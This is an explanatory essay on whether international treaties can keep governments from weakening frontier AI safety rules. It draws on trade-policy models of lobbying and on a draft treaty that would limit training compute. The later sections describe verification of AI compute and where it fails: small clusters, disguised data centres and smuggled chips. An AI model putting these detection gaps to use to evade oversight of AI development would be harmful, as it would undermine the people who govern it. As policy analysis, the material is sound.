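# International agreements as a safeguard against weakening frontier AI safety rules

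## Why governments weaken rules they have adopted

In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, which sets duties for, among other things, AI systems in sensitive uses such as sorting job applications and scoring exams. Most of those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

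Governments delay, weaken and repeal rules in every field, sometimes for good reasons. Some of the rules now at risk aim to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems. One proposal is to protect these rules by writing them into an international agreement, so that a government that later wanted to weaken them would have to break a promise to other governments.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because that group changes every few months, lawmakers look for a measurable proxy, and many use the amount of computation a developer spends on training a model. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released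 it, while the developer can report the planned computation beforehand. He puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10^21 operations and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as many. The AI Act sets its threshold for the top class of models at 10^25.

Any such threshold becomes outdated as the technology advances, so the amended text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change it without a new law. The European Parliament or the Council of member governments can block a change within three months. Changing the threshold can keep the law focused on frontier models, but it can also remove companies from the law's reach.

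A frontier safety rule is a legal duty on developers of frontier AI that is meant to prevent severe harm. Examples are duties to test models, report incidents, undergo audits or limit training. A rollback is any later weakening of an adopted rule, wise or not, through repeal, delay, narrower scope, lower penalties or non-enforcement. The European postponement was a rollback, but not of a frontier safety rule, because the postponed duties depend on what people use an AI system for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists uses ranging from CV-sorting software to robot-assisted surgery.

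Lobbying is the effort to influence officials' decisions on behalf of an interest, through letters, meetings, testimony or campaign money. When Connecticut's legislature passed a broad AI law in 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wrote to the governor asking him to veto it, but he signed it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Companies can lobby over an international agreement at two stages. They can try to influence its terms before governments conclude it (ex-ante lobbying), and afterwards they can try to influence how each government uses the discretion the agreement leaves it (ex-post lobbying).

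### Promises that go stale

Time inconsistency occurs when the best policy to announce today is one its maker will not want to carry out later. For example, a woman goes to bed planning to run at six, but at six she wants to keep sleeping. Her preference has changed because the discomfort of getting up is now immediate, not because she has learned anything new. If she expects this, she may arrange to meet a friend at the park, so that staying in bed would let the friend down. The appointment is a commitment device, an arrangement made now that makes it harder or impossible to reverse a decision later.

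Governments have had the same trouble with inflation. A finance minister has reason to promise low inflation, because firms and unions that believe the promise will settle for modest rises in prices and wages. But once they have signed their contracts, a minister facing an election gains from cheap credit, which raises employment for a while and prices afterwards. Firms and unions expect this, so they ask for more at the start, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Many countries have responded by handing control of interest rates to a central bank that takes no instructions from ministers. Parliament can still change the law governing the bank, but it would have to do so openly and with some effort, which is usually enough to make the promise believable.

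A government could weaken a frontier safety rule in the same way. It announces that no developer may release a model that fails a safety test. Then a model fails, its developer is a large employer, and a foreign rival is a few months behind. The government is tempted to waive the rule once, and a developer that expects the waiver has less reason to prepare for the test.

A government may also drop a rule because it has learned that the rule does not work. The European Union gave reasons of this kind in its regulation of July 2026: the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance, and the burden was heavier than expected. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reported that lawmakers had fast-tracked the change amid concerns from industry and member states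 about readiness. These accounts are compatible, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the decision was due to learning and how much to pressure. A commitment device that stops a government from giving in to companies also makes it harder for the government to correct a mistake.

### Why safety rules are exposed

The costs of a frontier safety rule fall immediately on very few firms. Belfield expected international governance of frontier AI to concern five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and the European Commission likewise referred to "a handful of companies" in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). These firms could face substantial requirements. For example, two members of the US House of Representatives published a draft in June 2026 that would apply to developers of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Broadband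 Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), they would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and open their records, staff and systems to them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company facing such requirements can work out what a weaker rule would be worth to it, and a handful of companies can easily agree on a common request.

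The same draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a model that helps to build a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Nobody knows in advance that they would be among the victims, so nobody lobbies for the rule on those grounds. And if the rule prevents an attack, voters see what they would have seen if there had never been any danger, so they can't easily tell whether the rule was needed.

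Elections strengthen the incentive to weaken rules. Voters choose the US House every two years and the European Parliament every five. A politician who relaxes a rule can point to investment or goodwill before the next vote, while any harm from the added risk may occur under a successor or not at all.

Rules can also expire by default. In the June draft, the auditing and transparency duties would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. Opponents of a rule with such a clause can end it by blocking renewal, without needing a majority for repeal.

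This is only a tendency, and some evidence weighs against it. Belfield expected in 2024 that compliance would cost a small fraction of what it costs to develop a frontier model, though he did not measure this. If he was right, firms may resist rules less because of the expense than because a regulator could delay a release. Companies also do not oppose every duty. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, named disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing as measures that both the large developers and safety advocates support.

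### How an agreement comes to bind a state

A treaty binds a state only after several steps, and a government can stop at any of them. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence shows how long they can take. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the European Union and with more members.)

A state first signs the treaty, declaring that it intends to go further. Until it does, it owes the other states little beyond refraining from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union.

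The next step is ratification, the act by which a state formally accepts the treaty's duties, normally after its legislature has agreed. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026.

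Even then, the treaty may bind nobody, because most treaties enter into force only after a set number of parties ratify them. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by the Council's member states (Wahl, 2025, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). On 23 October 2026, more than two years after the first signatures, the Dutch treaty database showed only one, by the European Union, which is not a member state.

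Even when a treaty is in force, its duties fall on states, whereas frontier developers are companies. Each government therefore has to put the duties into domestic law, through a new statute or an existing one, before a regulator can enforce them against a firm. The convention gives governments a wide choice in how they do this. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to private actors, Ukraine declared that it would take "other appropriate measures", and the European Union declared that it would apply them through the AI Act. Less than eight weeks after making that declaration, the Union amended the AI Act and postponed the duties described at the start. This broke no promise, because the convention was not in force and the declaration names the Act without requiring its contents to stay the same. A treaty can protect a domestic rule from rollback only to the extent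 that it specifies what the rule must contain.

Finally, states can leave an agreement. A withdrawal clause sets out the procedure and the notice period. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it cites extraordinary events. A government that follows the clause does not violate the agreement, so the agreement binds it only for the notice period and otherwise restrains it only through what it would lose by leaving. A separate problem is a government that stays but quietly stops complying. The other parties can detect this only if the treaty provides for verification, meaning ways to check one another's compliance.

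### The frontier rules that exist

The European Union has frontier safety rules in force. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of its top class of models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", to notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*). The first duty listed in *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) is to evaluate the model. The law firm Steptoe reports in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) that the 2026 amendments did not suspend or defer these duties.

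The United States has no federal frontier safety statute. California, New York and Illinois have each adopted a frontier safety law, and New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The heads of several AI companies signed a pledge at the White House on 29 September 2026. The pledge has no legal force, whereas in the European Union the same companies risk fines of up to 3% of global turnover (Euronews, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026).

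Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. It would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviewers. The bill as introduced would also bar states from adding their own obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that this preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would reach the frontier laws of all three states. Congress could thus create the first federal frontier rule and override the state ones in a single vote. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rule a minimum standard that states could exceed. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full new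 text was not yet out.

No treaty in force sets safety duties for frontier AI. The Council of Europe's convention, which Wahl describes as the first legally binding international instrument on AI, has not yet taken effect, and it focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union comes closest, because its founding treaties make the AI Act binding on 27 governments.

### What might hold a rule in place

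People who want frontier safety rules to last disagree about how to protect them. Some would bind governments by treaty, perhaps with a non-regression clause, which is a promise not to lower existing levels of protection. Belfield sketches a version in which an international agency would certify national rules, and states without certified rules could not import advanced AI chips. A government considering a rollback would then have to weigh the companies' complaints against losing those chips.

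Others want to keep the rules easy to change because they expect thresholds and tests to go out of date within a few years. They also fear that a treaty would lock in early mistakes or terms that the industry had managed to write into it.

Some people doubt that a treaty will come in time or hold once it does, so they want governments to commit through domestic measures instead. These include a regulator as independent as a central bank, and a federal minimum standard that leaves stricter state laws in force if the federal government later weakens its own rules.

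## The case for tying a government's hands by treaty

The most developed theory of such promises comes from the economics of trade. A tariff, or tax on imports, benefits domestic firms that compete with imports and raises prices for everyone else. These firms lobby for tariffs much as AI developers might lobby for weaker safety rules. Yet governments have signed hundreds of agreements that limit their tariffs.

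A government seems to have no reason to sign a treaty that takes away its power to sell favours to lobbies. In a standard account of lobbying, which the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman published in 1994, a lobby buys a favour with campaign contributions large enough to make up for what the government thinks it loses by adopting a worse policy. A government that receives full compensation is no worse off for selling the favour, and if it bargains well it comes out ahead.

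In *The Value of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Political Pressures* (1996, final version 1998), Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare show that what lobbies pay a government may not compensate for the damage protection does to the economy, because some of that damage happens before the government and the lobbies start bargaining.

### The loss that no lobby pays for

In the model, as Grossman (2016) describes it in *The Purpose of Trade Agreements*, the owners of a small country's capital first choose which of two industries to invest in. Their capital cannot then make the other industry's product. Next, industries with lobbies bargain with the government over tariffs and contributions. Finally, the government sets its policy, firms produce and households buy.

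When a lobby bargains with the government over a tariff, it has to compensate the government only for the harm the tariff will do from then on, such as higher prices. But investors who expected the tariff have already put too much capital into the industry that could get protection and too little into the other industry, so the country produces less than it could. Refusing the tariff now would not recover that loss, so the lobby does not have to pay for it. If the government had credibly ruled out tariffs beforehand, investors would have allocated their capital differently.

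Suppose, as an invented example, that repealing a frontier safety rule would be worth 10 to the industry and would be a loss of 12 to the public. The government counts each unit of public loss as 0.5 and each unit of industry support as 1. Repeal is therefore a loss of 6 to the government, so any amount of support between 6 and 10 leaves both it and the industry better off. They have a surplus of 4 to share.

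Companies, however, expected the government to sell the repeal, so they built products that make sense only without the rule and did not hire the people who would have run the tests. That investment harms the public by another 4, which the government counts as a loss of 2. If the government gets a share s of the surplus, it gains 4s from selling the repeal, but it has already lost 2 because companies expected the sale. It would have done better to bind itself if s is below one half, because 4s is then less than 2.

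With a quarter of the surplus, for instance, the government receives 7 from the companies. It loses 6 from the repeal and 2 from the bad investment, so it ends up 1 worse off than if it had been unable to repeal the rule. With three quarters of the surplus, it receives 9 and ends up 1 better off. The public loses 16 in both cases.

The example makes the case for a treaty look stronger than it is, because it holds the bad investment fixed. In the model, investors foresee how much they will have to pay for the favour. The more the government charges, the less the favour is worth to them and the less they distort their investment to get it. If the government's loss of 2 shrank in proportion as its share of the surplus rose, reaching zero when it took the whole surplus, it would want to be bound only when its share was below a third. As Grossman summarises the result, a government prefers to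 tie its hands when its bargaining position towards domestic interest groups is weak, but not when it is strong. The theory therefore does not predict that every government under pressure from lobbies will want a treaty.

Mexico may be a real case of a government tying its hands by treaty. Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare cite Fernando Salas and Jaime Zabludovsky, who argue that Mexico's main benefit from the North American Free Trade Agreement was a stronger commitment to open trade and investment.

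The argument also holds without specialised capital. Mitra (2002), in *Endogenous political organization and the value of trade agreements*, assumed that capital never moves between industries but that firms must pay a fixed cost to organise a lobby. A government with little bargaining power commits to free trade because firms would otherwise spend money organising. This version probably matters less for frontier AI, since the large developers already have lobbying operations.

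This can happen even when no one pays the government. Grossman describes a case, similar to one by Robert Staiger and Guido Tabellini, in which a fall in the world price of a product lowers its makers' wages. Some workers should move to better-paid jobs, but moving is costly. If they expect a government that dislikes inequality to rescue them with a tariff, more of them stay, and the government then grants the tariff because their wages are low. A government that wanted only to protect jobs at an AI company could fall into the same pattern.

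### How far an agreement goes, and how fast

Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare later extended the theory to two large countries in *A Political-Economy Theory of Trade Agreements* (2005, revised and published in 2007). These countries have two reasons to sign a trade agreement. It commits each government against its own lobbies, and it limits the harm their tariffs do to each other, since a large country's tariff pushes down the price it pays foreign producers.

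Each government maximises aW + C, where W is national welfare, C is contributions from its lobby, and a is the weight it gives to welfare. A low a means a government that cares a lot about contributions. Without an agreement, the tariff is

t = (1 − x)/3 + 2x/(3a)

where x is the share of the relevant capital that sits in the protected industry. The term (1 − x)/3 is the tariff that a government would choose for the sake of national welfare alone, given where the capital is. The term 2x/(3a) is the lobby's influence, which grows with the size of the industry and shrinks as the government gives more weight to welfare.

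After the governments sign, a fraction z of the protected industry's capital gets a chance to move elsewhere, and the size of the tariff cut depends on z. For a good that would cost 1 under free trade, with a at 1.5 and the strength of demand at 1.6, the formulas give a tariff of about 0.39 without an agreement. The protected industry then holds 48% of the capital, instead of the 20% it would hold under free trade. The agreement lowers the tariff only to 0.32 if none of the industry's capital can move, but to zero if all of it can.

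The difference comes from lobbying before the treaty is signed. Owners who can move their capital out of an industry lose nothing when it loses protection, so they do not resist, but those who cannot will pay to keep some protection. When capital cannot move, the government also gains nothing by committing itself against its own lobby, because a commitment cannot undo bad investments already made. The entire cut from 0.39 to 0.32 therefore comes from the harm that tariffs do abroad.

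Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare also worked out a version in which capital leaves the industry gradually. In the example, the agreement immediately cuts the tariff to 0.32, then lowers it gradually to zero as capital leaves. The immediate cut reflects the harm to the other country, while the gradual cuts serve as the commitment against domestic lobbies. Today's lobby consists of owners who can't yet move their capital, so they will pay for protection over the next few years, but not for protection in a distant future when they expect to have moved. If capital leaves at a rate of 10% a year, the industry in the example takes about nine years to reach its free-trade size. At 50% a year, it takes less than two.

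The two economists offered only what they called casual observations as evidence. For example, governments have opened agriculture to trade very little, and farmland cannot move to another industry. They knew of no study that had tested the link between mobile capital and deeper agreements.

### Why a domestic promise might not be enough

Grossman doubts that governments negotiate new treaties to restrain themselves. Negotiation is complicated and full of compromises, so a government that wants to resist its own lobbies could more easily amend its constitution. He thinks self-restraint better explains why countries join existing agreements. This objection is serious for frontier AI because there is no frontier safety treaty to join.

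*Anti-lobbying gains from international agreements* (Maggi 2019), a preliminary draft, makes a case for such agreements that depends on foreign lobbying. It is concerned with the resources that lobbying wastes. A campaign contribution moves money from one group to another, but lobbyists' time, offices and travel use up resources that could have produced something else.

In his model, a government sets one policy, such as a tariff. A domestic lobby wants it higher and a foreign lobby wants it lower. Each lobby decides whether to pay an unrecoverable access cost, and those that pay then bargain with the government over the policy and their contributions. A lobby's payoff is its profit under the resulting policy, minus its contributions and any access cost it paid. The government's payoff is again contributions plus national welfare weighted by a. Only the domestic lobby's access cost reduces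 national welfare, because the other country bears the foreign lobby's.

If access to the government is cheap enough, both lobbies pay for it, since neither wants the other to be the only one with access. An agreement that fixes the policy exactly leaves them nothing to bargain over, so neither pays. The gain is (1 + a) times the sum of the two access costs, because the lobbies keep the money and the governments also value each unit saved at a. With a at 0.5 and access costs of 2 each, the gain is 6, in addition to any gain from improving the policy itself.

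A constitutional rule could in principle prevent the domestic part of this waste. But if domestic lobbying costs nothing and only the foreign lobby wastes resources, the home government has no reason to bind itself, since it does not bear the cost. The foreign government would like the waste to stop but cannot change another country's constitution. The two governments can solve the problem only through an agreement in which each gives up some of the discretion that attracts the other's lobbyists. According to a figure Maggi cites, foreign interests spent at least $534.7 million to influence US policy in 2017.

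He argues that the saving from ending foreign lobbying adds to other reasons for an agreement but cannot replace them, because foreign companies lobby a government only if its policies affect them. Foreign lobbying can also do some good by pushing a tariff down towards the level that would be best for both countries. An agreement that ends the lobbying gains no extra value from this effect, and foreign lobbying can raise or lower the value of an agreement overall.

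Maggi works out only the case in which the two lobbies want opposite things. Foreign and domestic AI developers, however, may well both want lighter frontier safety rules. It seems reasonable to infer that foreign lobbying would then pull policy further from what both countries would choose together, which would strengthen the case for an agreement. But developers with the same aim could leave the expense of lobbying to one another, so an agreement might save less wasted spending.

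A treaty can use that tendency to leave the expense to others. When the United States announced tariffs on steel and aluminium in 2018, foreign governments and companies rushed to seek exemptions, and South Korea, Brazil, Argentina and Mexico were among those that got them. Maggi shows that a non-discrimination rule, which requires a government to treat all foreign countries alike, reduces this kind of lobbying. Under such a rule, a lobby that wins a concession also wins it for its competitors. By analogy, an AI agreement could require a government that relaxes a safety test to relax it for all developers. A company seeking a waiver for one model would then have to pay for a change that also helped its rivals. But with only five to ten companies involved, they might split the cost of lobbying.

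### Exact rules, ceilings and floors

An agreement can fix a policy exactly or only limit it. Trade agreements usually set a ceiling on tariffs and let governments charge less. The equivalent for a safety rule is a floor, which governments may exceed but not go below. Maggi notes that his analysis of ceilings also applies to floors such as minimum product standards. The 2007 and 2019 papers reach different conclusions about whether agreements should leave governments this discretion.

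In the 2007 paper, tariff ceilings do at least as well as exact tariffs and sometimes better. An exact tariff guarantees protection, so the lobby has no reason to keep paying once the governments have signed. Under a ceiling, the government can threaten to set a lower tariff, and the lobby has to keep paying to prevent that. Those payments make the protected industry less profitable, which discourages overinvestment. A floor on AI safety rules could work the same way. If a government would otherwise prefer a stricter rule, companies would have to keep supporting the government to hold the rule at the floor, which would make investments that depend on a lax rule less attractive.

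In the 2019 draft, the same room under the ceiling encourages wasteful lobbying. If the ceiling is above the tariff the government would choose without lobbying, the lobbies can still fight over the range in between, and if access is cheap they spend as much on it as they would without the agreement. If the ceiling is below the government's preferred tariff, the foreign lobby wants to push the tariff lower still, but it can do so only when the domestic lobby stays away. The domestic lobby can't get more than the ceiling, so it lobbies only when the foreign lobby does. As a result, each lobbies some of the time, and the agreement reduces the waste without ending it. A ceiling works as well as an exact rule only if it is so low that nobody gains from lobbying.

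Both results can hold because one concerns money given to politicians, which makes favours less profitable, and the other concerns money spent on offices and travel, which is wasted. Maggi reports that US lobbying expenditure is roughly ten times the contributions from political action committees, which suggests that waste is a large part of the total. But some lobbying gives officials useful information, and his model deliberately leaves out uncertainty, a main reason for wanting discretion. That omission is important for frontier AI because an exact rule would also freeze thresholds that go out of date.

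In Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare's model, the lobby keeps the tariff at the ceiling. Their figures for non-agricultural goods fit this fairly well in developed countries, which apply the ceiling rate to 85% of products, but badly in developing countries, where the share is 35%. If the same is true of floors, a floor in an AI agreement would become the actual rule wherever companies lobby hard. A country with a stricter rule could weaken it to the floor without breaking the agreement. To prevent rollback, the floor would have to be close to countries' existing rules.

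A government may also choose a loose limit on purpose. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* (Buzard 2020), a draft paper, assumes that governments value an industry's profits more when it lobbies harder but also count the cost of the lobbying. Such governments want less lobbying than the industry would choose, but often want some. They can set the limit low enough to restrain the lobby but high enough that it keeps contributing.

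An escape clause lets a government suspend its treaty obligations for a time. Economists have often justified such clauses as a way to relieve political pressure at home when it becomes too strong to resist, but if strong pressure is enough to trigger the clause, lobbies will create it. Buzard argues that this explains why the World Trade Organization (WTO) ties its own escape clause to measurable economic conditions. An AI agreement that let a government suspend testing duties when industry found them too burdensome would invite the same lobbying. A condition that companies cannot bring about by complaining, such as a shortage of qualified auditors that an outside body has confirmed, would be harder to abuse.

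### Ratification, successors and voters

An agreement also has to get through the legislature. *Trade Agreements in the Shadow of Lobbying* (Buzard, 2017) models governments in which the executive negotiates an agreement and the legislature, under pressure from firms, can block it. Firms put less effort into preventing ratification when the agreement sets higher tariffs, so executives agree to higher tariffs than they would like. If the same reasoning holds for AI, negotiators would accept weaker minimum safety rules to reduce companies' opposition, which would make a treaty easier to get but less protective.

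A government may also sign a treaty to restrain its successors. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik made this argument about human rights treaties in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000). When European governments negotiated the European Convention on Human Rights after the Second World War, the firmest support for binding enforcement came from countries that had recently become democracies or returned to democracy, while long-established democracies such as Britain resisted it. Moravcsik argues that the new democracies feared a future government might dismantle their democratic institutions, and accepted judgment by an outside court because it would make that harder.

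A government that has just passed a frontier safety rule and may lose the next election is in a similar position, and it may want a treaty even if it trusts its own resolve. The trade models' condition on bargaining power does not apply to this motive, because a government that bargains well with companies today may still worry about its successor. However, a party that expects to stay in power has less reason to sign. A successor elected on a promise to repeal the rule can also fairly object that it never agreed to be bound, and preventing voters from choosing a lighter rule for AI testing is harder to defend than preventing a return to dictatorship.

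Leaders also have an electoral motive for signing treaties. According to *Why Democracies Cooperate More*, trade agreements help leaders stay in office by giving voters information about what they are doing. Voters rarely notice when a regulator relaxes a technical test, but they might notice if another government publicly accused theirs of breaking a treaty, provided the treaty was specific enough to support the accusation.

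### Applying the trade models to AI

These economists wrote about tariffs, so any application to AI is inference. The counterpart of the protected industry is the part of the AI business that is profitable only if a government weakens its rule, such as a model that would fail a required test or a training run above a legal limit.

For rules on testing, reporting and audits, most of the capital looks mobile, because a data centre can run a model that passed its tests as easily as one that did not, and can also sell ordinary computing services. Its owner therefore loses little when the rule becomes permanent. A limit on training would reduce the value of a cluster of chips built for the largest training runs, although the cluster could still run existing models for customers. Chips also age quickly, and a company that does not replace them is in effect moving its capital elsewhere. If owners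 replace chips about every five years, capital leaves at very roughly 20% a year, and the transition in the earlier example would take a little over four years. Buildings and power supplies last much longer, but they have other uses.

Trained models are the hardest of a developer's assets to convert to another use. A developer that has spent heavily on a model cannot turn it into a different one, so it has a strong reason to ask that new duties apply only to later models.

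On this reading, governments could agree on strict testing and reporting duties and apply them soon. Limits on training would start mild and tighten over several years, with exemptions for existing models. Any provisions addressing danger to other countries would apply from the beginning. The theory also favours signing early, because a promise prevents bad investment only if companies hear it before they invest. In the model, a promise made after all the capital is in place has no value as a restraint on domestic lobbies. If investors expect a credible agreement, some of them change course before it takes effect.

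An important weakness in the comparison is that the trade model assumes investors enter a protected industry until it pays no better than any other. This is why the industry's lobby does not care about protection in the long run, and why mobile capital leads to deep agreements. Frontier AI has few developers, and if they can keep competitors out, a weaker rule may stay valuable to them for many years. They would then fight a permanent commitment even if they could easily put their chips to other uses. Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare acknowledge that their result depends on free entry, though they expect protection to be worth more in the short run than in the long run even without it.

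In the model, capital moves only between industries at home, but companies can also move between countries. A developer that can credibly threaten to build its next data centre abroad weakens the government's bargaining position. According to the theory, a weaker government has more reason to bind itself. It also has more reason to want other governments bound by the same rule, so that the threat loses its force, and a purely domestic commitment cannot bind them.

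A government bound by treaty not to repeal a rule may still be able to weaken it by other means. Grossman describes work by Daniel Brou and Michele Ruta, who found that an agreement limiting only tariffs does little as a commitment if the government can help the same firms with subsidies. Nuno Limão and Patricia Tovar found, however, that a government may gain from giving up tariffs even if it keeps other trade barriers, because those barriers waste part of what they transfer and the government is therefore less tempted to use them. For an AI rule, the obvious substitute is non-enforcement. A government could leave the law untouched and cut the regulator's staff, which has almost no downside for the government and gives companies much of what they wanted. An agreement that protected only the text of the law would therefore do little to prevent rollback.

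### The assumption that governments keep the agreement

The trade models mostly assume that agreements will be enforced. Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare assume that governments can enforce an international agreement perfectly but cannot commit themselves at home, which biases the comparison in favour of treaties. They suspect that the threat of foreign punishment could hold a government to a promise when domestic consequences alone would not, but they do not prove it. Buzard finds that lobbying makes cooperation harder to sustain when governments can rely only on the threat of future retaliation.

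As Grossman points out, no higher authority can compel a government to keep its word, so a treaty can deter a breach only through punishments that the other parties would carry out. They have a reason to retaliate only if the breach harms them. A tariff harms foreign exporters immediately and visibly. A weaker safety rule harms other countries only if the danger can cross borders, as it could with AI systems that help people carry out cyberattacks, and even then the harm is a somewhat higher chance of an accident or attack. Foreign governments may not notice the change or may disagree about how much it matters. Where a rule mainly protects a country's own residents, other governments have little reason to defend it.

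Retaliation in kind, the usual punishment in trade agreements, does not work for AI safety rules either. A country whose partner raises tariffs can raise its own, which hurts the partner's exporters. If a country responded to a partner's weaker safety rules by weakening its own, it would put its citizens in more danger and please its AI companies. The partner's companies might also be pleased, since their lighter rules would no longer be unusual. An AI agreement would need a penalty that the offending country's companies dislike, such as the loss of access to advanced chips that Belfield proposed.

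## Proposed AI agreements and the clauses meant to make them hold

A government that regrets an AI agreement can try to change its terms, leave it, break it in secret or stop enforcing it at home. Other governments cannot effectively retaliate by weakening their own safety rules, so most proposals rely on penalties involving chips, trade or, in one case, military force.

### A halt policed by the United States and China

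The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to stop the race towards superintelligence, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The team wants governments to prevent anyone from building it until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades.

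A draft agreement from November 2025 would ban training a new model with more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. The limit on further training of models that existed before the agreement would be 10^23, because anyone can already download many of the large ones and governments cannot recall them. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission, while those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site.

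Governments would enforce these limits by monitoring chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Countries outside the agreement normally could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

A later US or Chinese government that wanted looser limits would need the other's consent, because amendments require consensus in an Executive Council that at first consists of those two countries. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules, but it works only while at least one of the two governments resists that pressure. If companies won over both, the two could raise the limit and no other member could stop them. The head of the agreement's technical body can also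 exempt activities they consider safe, even above 10^24, unless a Council member objects. Companies that could not get the limit changed would therefore have a strong incentive to lobby for exemptions.

A country may leave on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During those months, it must place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under Council-approved control or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues say this goes further than the withdrawal clauses they readily found in past treaties. This requirement would also change the industry's incentives, because a company that persuaded its government to leave would lose its data centres.

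But a government determined to leave might keep the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. For example, American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, or manufacturers could build chips that need repeated licence renewals from several countries to keep working.

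The draft also lets a member act without the Council's prior approval, including by force, if it has credible evidence that any country is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The member should normally try measures such as sanctions and visa bans first, but it may then sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, and the other members promise not to treat this as aggression. A small country would have to take that threat seriously, but it is harder to believe that China or the United States would bomb the other's data centres because a new government there had raised a training limit.

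The United States and China could also obstruct enforcement more quietly. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the Council's consensus, so each could block inspections on its own territory. Each could presumably also refuse to agree on the technical body's budget. But neither could weaken the training limits merely by cutting its own regulator's staff, because foreign inspectors would still be in the declared data centres. Their presence is the draft's best protection against rollback. It only partly protects the draft's ban on some AI research, because each country's own agency would punish violations of that ban.

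Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to the treaty, starting with joint declarations and voluntary information sharing. The formal agreement comes only at the fourth of six stages. Until then, a new government could stop cooperating without facing any of these penalties.

### What inspectors can count

Governments repeal safety laws in public, so other countries can easily notice. Breaches are harder to detect when a government cheats in secret or leaves a law unenforced. Suppose a secret breach is worth G to a government, other countries would discover it with probability p, and the government would then lose L. On average, the government gains from the breach if G is greater than p × L, so even a severe penalty deters little if other countries rarely discover breaches.

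Detection also helps governments that intend to comply. Companies that want a rule relaxed can claim that foreign rivals are cheating, and officials who cannot check will find the claim hard to rebut.

Inspectors would start with the chips, because few companies make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each export-controlled good in the nuclear industry has between 6 and 59. Sales records would therefore show where most chips went. They would miss smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

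The next step is to find the data centres. One H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat of a site that size. A government could disguise a data centre as another heavy user of electricity, so inspectors would also visit places such as aluminium smelters.

Inspectors then have the harder task of working out what the chips are doing. With present methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so inspectors could install slow cables that make large training runs impractical. They could also measure power use, or repeat a sample of the operator's declared work and compare the results. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the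 auditor learns nothing else about its work. Monitoring built into the chips would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a version able to resist government tampering would take two to five years to develop.

Small clusters are the main gap. The table below combines the draft's estimates of training time and ease of detection with Belfield's figure for GPT-4.

| Chips as powerful as an H100 | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 | How easy to find |
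|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 23 days | Probably fairly easy |
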